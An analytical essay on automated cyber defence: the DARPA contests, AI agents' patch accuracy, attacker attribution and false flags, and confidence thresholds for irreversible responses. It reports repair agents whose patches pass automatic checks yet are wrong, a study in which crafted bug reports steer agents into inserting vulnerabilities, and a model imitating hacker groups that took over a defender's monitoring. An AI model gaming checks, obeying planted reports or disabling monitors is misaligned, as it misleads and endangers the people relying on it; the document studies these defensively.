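Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program failed tests of its normal functions or used noticeably more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if every attack on the program failed and 1 if any succeeded. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rose as the machine's own attacks succeeded against more rivals. The score was the product of these three terms, so a program that no longer worked scored zero even if every attack on it failed.

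A system that replaced a program lost all availability for that program in that round. The organisers wanted to imitate the disruption of taking a real service offline, and the delay also gave rivals time to study the patched version.

Suppose 20 rounds remain and a machine has a patch that keeps 95% availability and stops every attack. Evaluation is the same either way, so it drops out. If the machine installs the patch, it scores nothing for the program this round and 2 × 0.95 in each of the other 19. If it keeps the original, and rivals have a chance *p* of a successful attack in each round, it expects 2 − *p* points a round. The comparison is

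$$2 \times 0.95 \times 19 = 36.1 \quad \text{against} \quad 20 \times (2 - p)$$

The patch pays only if *p* is above 0.195, or about 20% a round. Of the 3.9 points that the patch costs, 2 come from the lost round and 1.9 from the lasting loss of availability. With *n* rounds left and a patch that keeps availability *a*, the condition is

$$p > 2 - 2a\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

With only five rounds left, the same patch pays if *p* is above 48%. A flawless patch with 20 rounds left pays above 10%.

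An attack that has worked once will usually work again, so *p* jumps towards 1 as soon as a rival breaks in. Leaving the program alone then yields about 20 points over 20 rounds, compared with 36.1 for patching it. Rivals successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 programs during the contest, so *p* was low for most of them before a break-in. Price and colleagues conclude that machines would have scored higher by patching only after a successful attack.

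That advice depends on the penalty for a break-in being small. A successful attack took away one point, multiplied by the other terms, and a program that escaped attack in the next round returned to full marks. A hospital cannot get stolen patient records back. If a successful attack takes away *L* points instead of one, the condition for the patch above becomes *pL* > 0.195, so at *L* = 10 the patch is worthwhile once *p* reaches about 2%. A hospital would also lose more than two points by taking some services offline, which raises the threshold again.

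The machines made mistakes that the formula does not capture. The one that Price and colleagues call Team A sensibly waited for a break-in before patching. But it kept its patches in place even when the organisers reported that a patched program had zero availability, because its builders had at the last minute removed the code for handling such reports. Team B's machine patched nearly everything in advance and returned to the original program whenever availability fell, so it sometimes withdrew working patches because an unrelated program on the same computer was using up the processor. At least two teams badly slowed their own services with faulty patches. An engineer could probably have spotted these problems quickly, but the rules allowed nobody to step in.

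### Third place for doing nothing

DARPA released the score data after the contest, and an independent analyst used it to calculate what a machine would have scored if it had installed no patches and launched no attacks. The published scores are the formula's result multiplied by 100, so that machine would have received 200 points for each program in each round when no one successfully attacked any copy of it, and 100 points otherwise.

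| System | Total score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| *Doing nothing (imaginary)* | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a system that did nothing would have placed third and won $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too late.

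The analyst cautioned that the calculation assumes DARPA's round-by-round scores are correct, because the analyst could not audit them all. The analyst also noted that a machine may have launched some attacks after all its rivals had patched. Those attacks scored against no rival but might have worked on a machine that never patched, in which case 258,500 is too high.

The idle machine does well mainly because successful attacks were rare. In the qualifying event a year earlier, the organisers tested every program with attacks they knew worked on the original, so a machine that returned it unchanged scored zero. As AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit, real defenders will probably face conditions more like the qualifying event, and waiting will look worse than it did in 2016.

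### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on copies of open-source projects such as curl, which transfers files, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. The organisers had planted flaws in the code. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. Patches earned more points than proofs that a flaw existed, and the organisers halved the points for last-minute submissions.

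According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The published percentages differ because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the count to 63.

| | Number | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
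| Found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The systems patched 68% of all 63 vulnerabilities and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA confusingly describes the 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". These totals pool the work of seven systems, so an organisation that ran just one should expect fewer patches.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than patches. In the award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney counts a successful task as a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report, or a bundle that links several of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, though that money also paid for the other work and for different teams patching the same flaw.

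The systems also found real flaws in software that people use, beyond those planted for the contest. DARPA counted 18 of these unplanted flaws and 11 patches for them. *SoK*, a systematic study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25 flaws and 12 patches.

### Wrong patches and stalled machines

Zhang and colleagues examined the contest database and the code of all seven systems. Some of the researchers had built the winning system, Atlantis, and others had organised the contest, so they had unusually good access and some stake in the results. They found that 84% of the patches from Atlantis were correct, as were 79% of those from Buttercup, which came second.

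Two simpler AI agents also tried to fix the same 63 flaws. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often capped the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

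More testing seems to help. The more accurate contest systems ran each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticise the patch. One of them, Artiphishell, fuzzed for five minutes before submitting and had no wrong patches, though the small number it submitted and the particular flaws it happened to patch probably contributed.

Two other systems did much worse, with 32% and 23% of their patches correct. Most of the bad submissions came in bursts on one or two projects, apparently because the systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Errors carried a light penalty: a system that was right half the time on a project lost only 6% of its points there. RoboDuck, with 32%, came third and won $1.5 million. Anyone who lets a machine install every patch it writes would need to penalise errors far more heavily.

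Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Building Wireshark took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed both Buttercup and RoboDuck partway through the week. Another system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory and stopped, having produced little except 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Even Atlantis silently failed on every task from one Java project. The researchers estimate that a system using fairly basic techniques could have reached the top three if it had run without breaking down.

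These failures matter for unattended defence because a stalled system can look much like one that has found nothing wrong. A hospital that relied on such a system for patches would need a separate alarm for when it stopped working.

### What happened after the contest

The seven teams published their systems, but for months hardly anyone else could use them. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven depended on cloud infrastructure that the organisers had since shut down. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. The researchers built a platform for running such systems locally, moved the main bug-finding parts of Atlantis to it, and tested them on eight open-source projects. With a day and $50 of language-model use for each project, they found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe.

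After the contest, the platform tested patches automatically, but people decided which to deploy. People reviewed every patch before sending it to the project's maintainers. When Chin and colleagues wrote up the work, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six.

A good reason to keep people at that point is that a patch the maintainers accept reaches everyone who uses the program, whereas a patch that a hospital installs on its own copy affects only that hospital and those who rely on it. Even a report takes up reviewers' time. The curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

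DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H, which funds health research, wanted the systems used in working infrastructure, including hospitals. They offered another $1.4 million in prizes, and The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* notes that teams had to show they had deployed their technology to receive the money.

### Automated repair in late 2026

General-purpose coding agents have since overtaken the contest systems at writing patches. In February 2026 Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, tried ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 flaws and reviewed the 630 results by hand. The best combinations fixed about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for an agent from 2025 (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). But even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, most often because they changed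 the program's normal behaviour.

Some of the errors left a security hole. One flaw resembled the Log4j bug, in which a widely used logging tool fetched and ran code from addresses that an attacker supplied. The right fix was to switch off the lookup feature, but many agents kept it and only restricted which kinds of address it could use.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the toughest recent test of agents' patches. Its 213 tasks come from real flaws whose cause lay away from the place where the program crashed, and the code was altered so that agents could not simply recall the original patch. The benchmark checks each patch against many related attacks and compares the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version.

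| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Keeps normal behaviour | Does all of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 71% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 68% | 57% |
| Atlantis | 92% | 71% | 67% | 48% |
| Buttercup | 72% | 58% | 65% | 43% |
| RoboDuck | 47% | 40% | 52% | 30% |

The contest systems ran with current models here, so old models do not explain their lower scores. Raising the spending limit up to fivefold hardly helped the agents, and all 11 agents tested failed on the same 67 tasks. Shen and colleagues picked flaws that are hard to locate, so an ordinary mix would probably give better results. *Prism* (2026) reports the same pattern for a newer repair system. The system fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, but only 13 of the 21 whose cause was hardest to locate.

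Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes packed a function's inputs wrongly, and the program crashed later when another component tried to read them. An agent added a check at the point of the crash. Similar inputs could still crash the program elsewhere, and some wrongly packed inputs now passed the check, so the program kept running and gave wrong answers. People notice a crash at once, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months. By the test for reversibility in the previous section, such a patch can do lasting harm even though it is quick to remove.

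Attackers can also target the repair agent itself. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 750 bug reports that look harmless but steer an agent towards insecure code. In 52% of cases, the agents fixed the reported bug but also added the weakness the attacker wanted. A language model that screened the reports was right only 62% of the time. The test used three fairly cheap models, and stronger ones may resist better. Still, attackers who cannot break into a company's software might get its repair agent to add a vulnerability they can exploit. A system that acts only on flaws it has proved is less exposed to this than one that acts on any bug report it receives.

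### Acting alone on one's own software

This record supports letting an automated system patch its owner's software without approval under some conditions. The case is strongest when someone is already exploiting the flaw, because an unpatched program will then probably be compromised again. The owner also needs to keep the old version ready and be able to tolerate a few minutes of downtime. A company's public website might qualify. Software that controls radiotherapy machines would not, because an error could change a patient's dose, and a patch that passes every test still has perhaps a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

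A defender who keeps the old version also needs a sound rule for when to restore it. In 2016 Team A's machine had no working rule, and Team B's restored old versions for the wrong reasons. A defender could reduce both problems by running the old and new versions side by side on real requests for a while and having a person review any differences in their responses. This would have exposed the fault in the stricter PHP patch as soon as someone used the feature it broke. It would not catch an error that the old version already made, as in mruby.

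The contests offer almost no evidence about acting on other people's systems. In the 2016 contest, DARPA assigned the opponents, the computers belonging to each rival were known, and every team had agreed to be attacked. No team could attack through a hijacked third-party server, such as a hospital's. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems did not attack each other and ran their proofs of vulnerability only against test copies of the software. Neither contest included bystanders, so neither deducted points for harming them.

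The 2016 rules encouraged careless attacks because a failed attack carried no penalty. A few teams had their machines launch generic attacks when they had no working one. One machine guessed at the secret data it was supposed to steal, and once guessed right. Another team's attacks, after scoring, left the rival's computer running an endless loop that could slow the other programs on it. Price and colleagues observe that this made it hard to tell which program was to blame.

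## How an attacker is identified, and how the answer goes wrong

Unlike the machines in DARPA's contests, a hospital's agent starts with only an internet address and has to identify the machine, operator and sponsor behind an attack, which is called attribution. When Hospital A traced its intruders in May 2021, it found the right machines, but they belonged to the HSE and criminals were operating them. The addresses didn't show whether anyone was directing the criminals.

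How much a defender needs to know depends on the response. To block an address, the defender only needs to know which machine is sending the hostile traffic, because the block works no matter who owns the machine. To disable a server, the defender also needs to know who operates it, and ideally who else depends on it. Sanctions, indictments or military action against a state also require knowing who directed the operator, because a hacker in Moscow could be an army officer, a contractor, or a thief whom the police ignore.

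### What investigators look at

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the best account of the method, drawing on interviews and focus groups with working analysts. It divides the work into a technical layer (how the intrusion worked), an operational layer (the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile) and a strategic layer (who is responsible, and why). These layers only roughly correspond to machine, operator and sponsor, because a single line of code can bear on all three layers. Certainty usually falls as an investigation moves from the machine towards the sponsor.

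The table sorts the main kinds of evidence. The times are rough estimates, because cases vary enormously.

| Evidence | Mostly helps identify | When a defender has it | How an attacker can falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses | The machine | At once, from logs | Send the traffic through a hijacked machine |
| Reused code | The operator | Hours to weeks | Copy from another group's malware |
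| Servers the attacker has used before | The operator | Days to months, often with a court order | Break into another group's servers |
| Working hours and language | The operator | After weeks of observation | Work odd hours, plant foreign words |
| Intercepted messages, informants, aerial photographs | The sponsor | Months or years | With difficulty |

The source address on attack traffic may not be the attacker's. An attacker who only wants to flood a website can forge the address, since no reply is needed. Someone breaking into a computer needs the replies, so they use a relay, and the victim sees the relay's address.

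Code helps identify an attacker when few people could have had it. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important parts that were not in circulation. An analyst can learn almost nothing about who the attacker is from a tool that anyone can download.

How much a server helps identify an attacker depends largely on how the attacker got it. If the attacker rented it, the rental company will have registration records. If the attacker owns it, it may reveal a location. Tracing a hijacked server leads to another victim.

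Investigators widely use an attacker's working hours as evidence, along with language settings and slang left in the code. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers whose control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. Language settings and slang are also easy to fake.

Tracing an operator to a sponsor often takes luck. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, found his photo album, and matched pictures in a folder named "office" to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous forgot to switch on the software that hid his address. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from such mistakes. An agent can look for them, but it can't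 make the attacker commit one before the ransomware runs.

Governments have sources that a hospital lacks. Moonlight Maze was a series of thefts from US government networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators checked old aerial photographs of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

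Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution improves with time and resources, that it gets worse as attackers become more skilled, and that no technical routine can fully automate it. The last claim still looks right for identifying an attack's sponsor, but it is too strong if it also covers identifying the attacking machine, which software does every day.

### Relays, forged clues and borrowed servers

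In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 US military computer systems while some 2,000 Marines were deploying to the Persian Gulf for a possible strike on Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, followed the traffic to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The timing and the provider led many military officials to suspect Iraq, according to congressional testimony carried by Information Security News. The deputy defence secretary called it "the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon has seen to date".

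The intruders were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, guided by an older Israeli teenager. Investigators took about three weeks to find them. An FBI document published by the National Security Archive describes a court-ordered tap on data traffic, searches of both California homes on 25 February, and interviews in front of the teenagers' parents, in which both confessed. The traffic did pass through a machine in the Emirates, as officials had believed, but they had wrongly inferred from this that the attack had a sponsor.

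The owners of hijacked machines helped the investigation. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) cites a *Washington Post* report that the first to alert the FBI was a small Californian internet provider whose systems the hackers had used to launch attacks. Another owner stopped a computer from deleting its old logs so that Air Force investigators could read them. A military AI agent that responded by wiping the hijacked machines could have erased the records investigators needed.

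Twenty years later, attackers planted misleading clues on purpose. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi stopped working and that the website went down, which left visitors unable to print their tickets.

Four days after the attack, analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky found an apparent link between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus, a group that Western governments tie to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record of the tools and versions used, called the Rich header, to most programs they build. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that wiped files was identical to one in Lazarus malware.

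The analysts thought this was too good to be true, so they checked the header against the program it came with, Securelist explains. The header listed a programming tool from 1998, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not yet exist in 1998, and its start-up code came from the tool's 2010 version. Somebody had copied the header from elsewhere. The analysts also found a second copy of the malware with a genuine header. The attackers had apparently compiled it in a hurry just after the main attack and forgotten to add the fake header.

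Some companies noticed other clues that resembled the work of Chinese groups. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, found many leads but no conclusive answer, and suggested that the mixture of borrowed code may have been there to confuse researchers. In March, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted habits previously seen in Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but still left the question of attribution open.

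The UK and US governments publicly attributed the attack 32 months after it happened. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) blames Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, with a probability of at least 95%, and describes an attempt to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers. On the same day, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) named two officers who allegedly wrote parts of the malware. No court has tested the charges, and both governments may have reached their view long before they announced it. Sofacy is generally thought to be a different unit of the same service, so Kaspersky's hint was close but pointed to the wrong unit.

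An agent that compared fingerprints would have found a perfect match with Lazarus on 13 February. People discovered the forgery only because they distrusted the match and looked for evidence against it.

Turla, a hacking group probably based in Russia, used another group's equipment, so it did not need to forge anything. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated with support from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and its report, *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), describes how Turla broke into the systems of an Iranian hacking group and took its list of victims, its passwords and the code for its tools. Turla then scanned more than 3,500 addresses for back doors that the Iranians had left open, and used the Iranians' control servers to install its own malware on their victims' computers. The Iranians almost certainly did not know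 that Turla was doing this. *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites the security company Symantec in identifying the Iranian group as OilRig.

This case is a problem for a rule that allows disabling a server only when hackers run it. An investigator could prove that a control server belonged to OilRig and still be wrong about who had used it the night before. Disabling it would then hit hackers who had nothing to do with that intrusion, and possibly the state behind them.

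The tools were also an unreliable guide to the attacker's identity. In November 2017 and January 2018, the NCSC published advisories on Turla's use of two of them, Neuron and Nautilus. It did not announce until October 2019 that they were very likely Iranian. Until then, anyone who assumed that only Turla used them could have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

Egloff argues in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at identifying attackers and, contrary to conventional wisdom, have attributed much of the significant activity, though the process remains tedious. The Solar Sunrise investigation was quick at three weeks, but an agent facing ransomware has only minutes.

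### MonsterMind and deliberate provocation

In an August 2014 *Wired* interview, Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's secrets the year before, described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. According to the passage reproduced in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, its software would watch for traffic that looked like a known or suspected attack and block it from entering the country. Older programs could already do that, but MonsterMind would also fire back with no person involved.

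Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. He said someone in China could make an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

There is little evidence that MonsterMind worked this way. Zetter (2014), also in *Wired*, found few details and described a system still in development that "could be used" for retaliation. Business Insider reported that the NSA declined to comment on the operations Snowden described. But the objection applies to any system that strikes the apparent source of an attack, whether or not the NSA ever built this one.

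Attackers can also cause such mistakes deliberately. If they know that a defender's agent retaliates automatically, they can provoke it into attacking someone else. Suppose a gang wants to disrupt a hospital but cannot get into its important systems. Instead, it hijacks a display screen in the lobby and uses it to launch a crude attack on a bank that has such an agent. The attack fails, as the gang expected, but the bank's agent responds by disabling whatever it finds at the hospital's public address. All the hospital's computers may share that address, so the agent could disable the gateway that connects them to the internet. The hospital's logs would then show an attack by the bank.

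Such a provocation takes much less skill than the Olympic forgery. It has to fool one agent for only a few seconds, whereas a false flag must survive months of expert scrutiny to protect the attacker. Exposing the provocation afterwards does not repair the hospital's gateway. The attacker can also rehearse by sending small attacks from its own machines and noting which ones draw a response. The rehearsal is more reliable if the agent responds consistently, which is normally desirable in automated defence.

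If an attacker tricks an agent into blocking a supplier's address, the defender can restore the connection. If the attacker instead tricks an agent into disabling the wrong server, the agent harms someone who never agreed to the risk. If that server belongs to a state, the state may retaliate.

### Why most of the targets may be innocent

Even without provocation, an agent that classifies most machines correctly can still choose mostly wrong targets. Suppose an attack comes from 1,000 machines, of which 50 belong to the attacker and 950 are hijacked. To disable only the attacker's machines, the defender's agent uses a classifier, a program that sorts machines into the two kinds. The classifier flags 90% of the attacker's machines and 5% of the hijacked ones. That is 45 of the attacker's machines and about 48 hijacked ones, so slightly more than half of the flagged machines are hijacked.

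It therefore flags 45 machines correctly. It also flags 5% of 950, or about 48, wrongly. Fewer than half of its targets belong to the attacker. In general, if $b$ is the share of machines that belong to the attacker, $d$ the share of those that the classifier flags, and $f$ the share of hijacked machines that it flags by mistake, then

$$\text{share of targets that are right} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

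The classifier's performance depends heavily on $b$, the base rate, so it does very well against an attacker who rents most of the machines and very badly against one who runs a large botnet.

| Attacker's machines, out of 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of targets that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.8 | 8% |

Finding more of the attacker's machines hardly helps. If the classifier caught all 50 instead of 45, the share of correct targets would rise only from 49% to 51%. The defender has to flag fewer hijacked machines by mistake. For 95% of the targets to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one hijacked machine in 400, compared with one in 20 now.

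Provocation makes these errors more common. Suppose the attacker disguises 50 of the hijacked machines so well that the classifier flags them as often as the attacker's own. It now wrongly flags 45 of those 50 and another 45 of the remaining 900. Only a third of the machines it flags belong to the attacker, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

The 5% error rate may also be too low. A defender would have to measure it on past attacks in which somebody eventually established who owned each machine. If Rid and Buchanan are right about slips, those cases will disproportionately involve careless attackers. The error rate against careful attackers could be much higher, and the defender would have few solved cases to measure it on.

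### How well AI models identify attackers

Researchers have mostly tested AI models on naming the operator, the group that carried out an attack. In *AURA* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose among more than 150 known groups and ranked the right one first in 63% of cases and in its top two in 73%. All four models tested were significantly better at naming the country, so a model can have a fair idea of the sponsor's country without knowing the operator.

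Newer models score higher on some tests and much lower on others. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares ten models on two sets of attribution questions, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. CTI-Bench also has a lenient score, which gives credit for naming a related group.

| Model | CTI-Bench, strict | CTI-Bench, lenient | AthenaBench, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
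| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |

Lenient grading, which also accepts a related group, adds up to 30 percentage points. That may be fair for an analyst who wants a list of suspects, but an agent choosing a target needs the exact group. Most of the gap between the two tests remains under strict grading, so the questions probably differ in difficulty. Stronger models have come out since and would probably do better on both tests, but a security team that had seen only the CTI-Bench score would have badly overestimated how well Sonnet 4.6 could do on the other set.

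These tests also start late in the investigation. CTI-Bench gives the model a written report on an attack, with the group's name removed, so people have already collected and selected the evidence. An agent responding to an intrusion in progress has raw logs instead. A high score doesn't show that a model would have detected the Olympic forgery, either. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) treats detecting such deception as a separate task, in which the model must decide whether a clue, such as text copied from another group's tools, was planted to mislead.

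A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) cites work by Mezzi and colleagues in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, particularly when they had few labelled examples to learn from. An agent that acted whenever its stated confidence reached 90% may therefore name the wrong attacker more than one time in ten.

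### When attackers share the same AI tools

Balassone and colleagues tested whether AI will erase the habits that analysts use to tell groups apart. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) using a public catalogue of each group's techniques. The agents attacked two practice networks over 20 runs, while another AI agent defended them.

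The model began the same way whichever group it was imitating, by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. Its techniques differed between groups only when it got further in, which happened on just one of the networks. There, between 55% and 80% of the techniques it used were in the catalogue's entry for the group it was imitating. In eight of ten runs on that network, it also took over the defender's monitoring software, which is not in any of the five entries.

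The experiment by Balassone and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that anyone with access to a good model could now pass for a state's hackers. The catalogue entries overlap, so a technique that fits one group may fit several, and the study reports no test in which analysts tried to name the group from the evidence. The model also sent out no custom malware, did not try to cover its tracks and did not encrypt its control traffic, so an analyst used to the real groups might well have noticed that something was missing. All the main runs used one attacking model in one software framework, though a preliminary check in a different framework reproduced the results for two of the five groups.

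The similarity at the start of each run is the more worrying result for automatic defence. Groups already share tools such as Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing security. If they also come to share AI agents, the first hour of an intrusion may look much the same whoever is behind it, and that is when a defensive agent would have to decide whether to strike back. Evidence that AI tools don't change, such as who paid for the servers or what the thieves did with the data, takes longer to gather.

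Commercial AI services may supply some new evidence, because the company that runs the model can see which account gave the instructions. The victim would get that information only if the company agreed to share it or a court ordered it to. If the attacker used a stolen account, the name on it would be that of the account's owner, who is also a victim.

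## How sure an agent should be before acting

An investigation into an attack usually ends with a probability, and somebody then has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Let $p$ be the chance that an agent is right about its target, $B$ the loss that a correct action prevents, and $H$ the harm that a mistaken one does. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $H$ with probability $1-p$. On average it pays only if

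$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a success prevents, the agent must be more than 50% sure before acting. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, it must be more than 90% sure. The patching calculation for the 2016 contest was a version of this rule.

However, an agent should often compare an irreversible action with a milder one rather than with doing nothing. Suppose disabling a hostile server would prevent 100 units of harm and disabling the wrong one would cause 300. Compared with doing nothing, the agent would need to be at least 75% sure that it had the right server. If blocking the server's address would already prevent 95 units, disabling it would prevent only 5 more, and the threshold would rise to 300/305, or about 98%.

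### Whose losses count

$H$, the harm done if the agent is wrong, should include everybody's losses. Suppose a company's agent wants to disable a server that it thinks an attacker runs. If the agent is right, the company saves 100. If the server belongs to a clinic, the company loses 50 in legal costs and the clinic loses 850. Counting only its own losses, the company would let the agent act when it was 33% sure, and so twice as likely to be wrong as right. If the company also counted the clinic's losses, the agent would need to be 90% sure.

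Bystanders can also lose when the agent is right, for instance if the attacker's server holds other victims' decryption keys. Those losses reduce $B$.

Any fixed confidence cutoff implies a judgment about how the harm of a wrong decision compares with the benefit of a right one, even if nobody has worked it out. The alert-sorting system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) closes an alert when a language model labels it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, or 0.9 in a stricter configuration. By the formula, a cutoff of 0.7 makes sense only if the harm of wrongly closing an alert is at most 2.3 times the benefit of rightly closing one. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that benefit at about an hour of an analyst's time. A missed intrusion can do far more harm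 than the loss of 2.3 hours of that time, although a later alert may still catch it.

Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike asked its analysts what standard they wanted. The analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the closures were right, and moving alerts to the front of the queue if 99% of those were right. People probably set such standards by feel, because the formula suggests that closing alerts should require the stricter standard. A wrongly closed alert may hide an attack, while a false alarm at the front of the queue wastes an hour.

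The prompt in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) at least states explicitly that missing an attack is substantially worse than passing a harmless event to an analyst. The model can close an alert only if it has positive evidence of an innocent explanation or the payload shows no sign of an attack. But the prompt doesn't quantify "substantially", so nobody can check whether the model applies the right threshold.

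### The value of waiting

The basic rule treats the decision as now or never. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed why that can be a mistake when an action is irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The owner can keep the forest now and still clear it later, but nobody can restore a cleared forest after learning that it held something valuable. Quasi-option value is the extra value of being able to decide later, with better information, and it exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

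The same reasoning applies to wiping a server. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that an attacker controls it, a correct wipe saves 100, and a mistaken one costs 300. Wiping now is worth

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20$$

The threshold is 75%, so the basic rule permits the wipe. But the agent could instead block the server's traffic, wait until somebody establishes whether the suspicion is correct, and wipe only if it is. This option has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80, minus the harm caused by the delay. Waiting is better unless that harm exceeds 60, counting both any damage the attacker does in the meantime and any harm the block does to people who need the server.

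| How sure the agent is | Wipe now | Block, learn, then decide (before the cost of delay) | Most the delay may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −100 | 50 | 50 |
| 75% | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 95% | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| 99% | 96 | 99 | 3 |

An agent that is 50% sure would otherwise leave the server alone, so the value of waiting is compared with zero. Waiting is worth most at the threshold, where acting and not acting have equal expected value under the basic rule. It is worth little when the agent is 99% sure, because there is little left to learn.

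Real investigations are sometimes wrong too. If the check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not an attacker controls the server, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 66. Waiting is then better than acting immediately unless the delay reduces that value by more than 46.

Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime, as the OECD chapter points out. More investigation can make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make AI agents overconfident. An agent that blocks a server and then searches for an hour might end up 97% confident despite having learned very little.

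Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption often fails in an intrusion. A wipe destroys evidence, which strengthens the case for waiting. But the case is weaker if blocking the attacker while waiting may prompt the attacker to go quiet.

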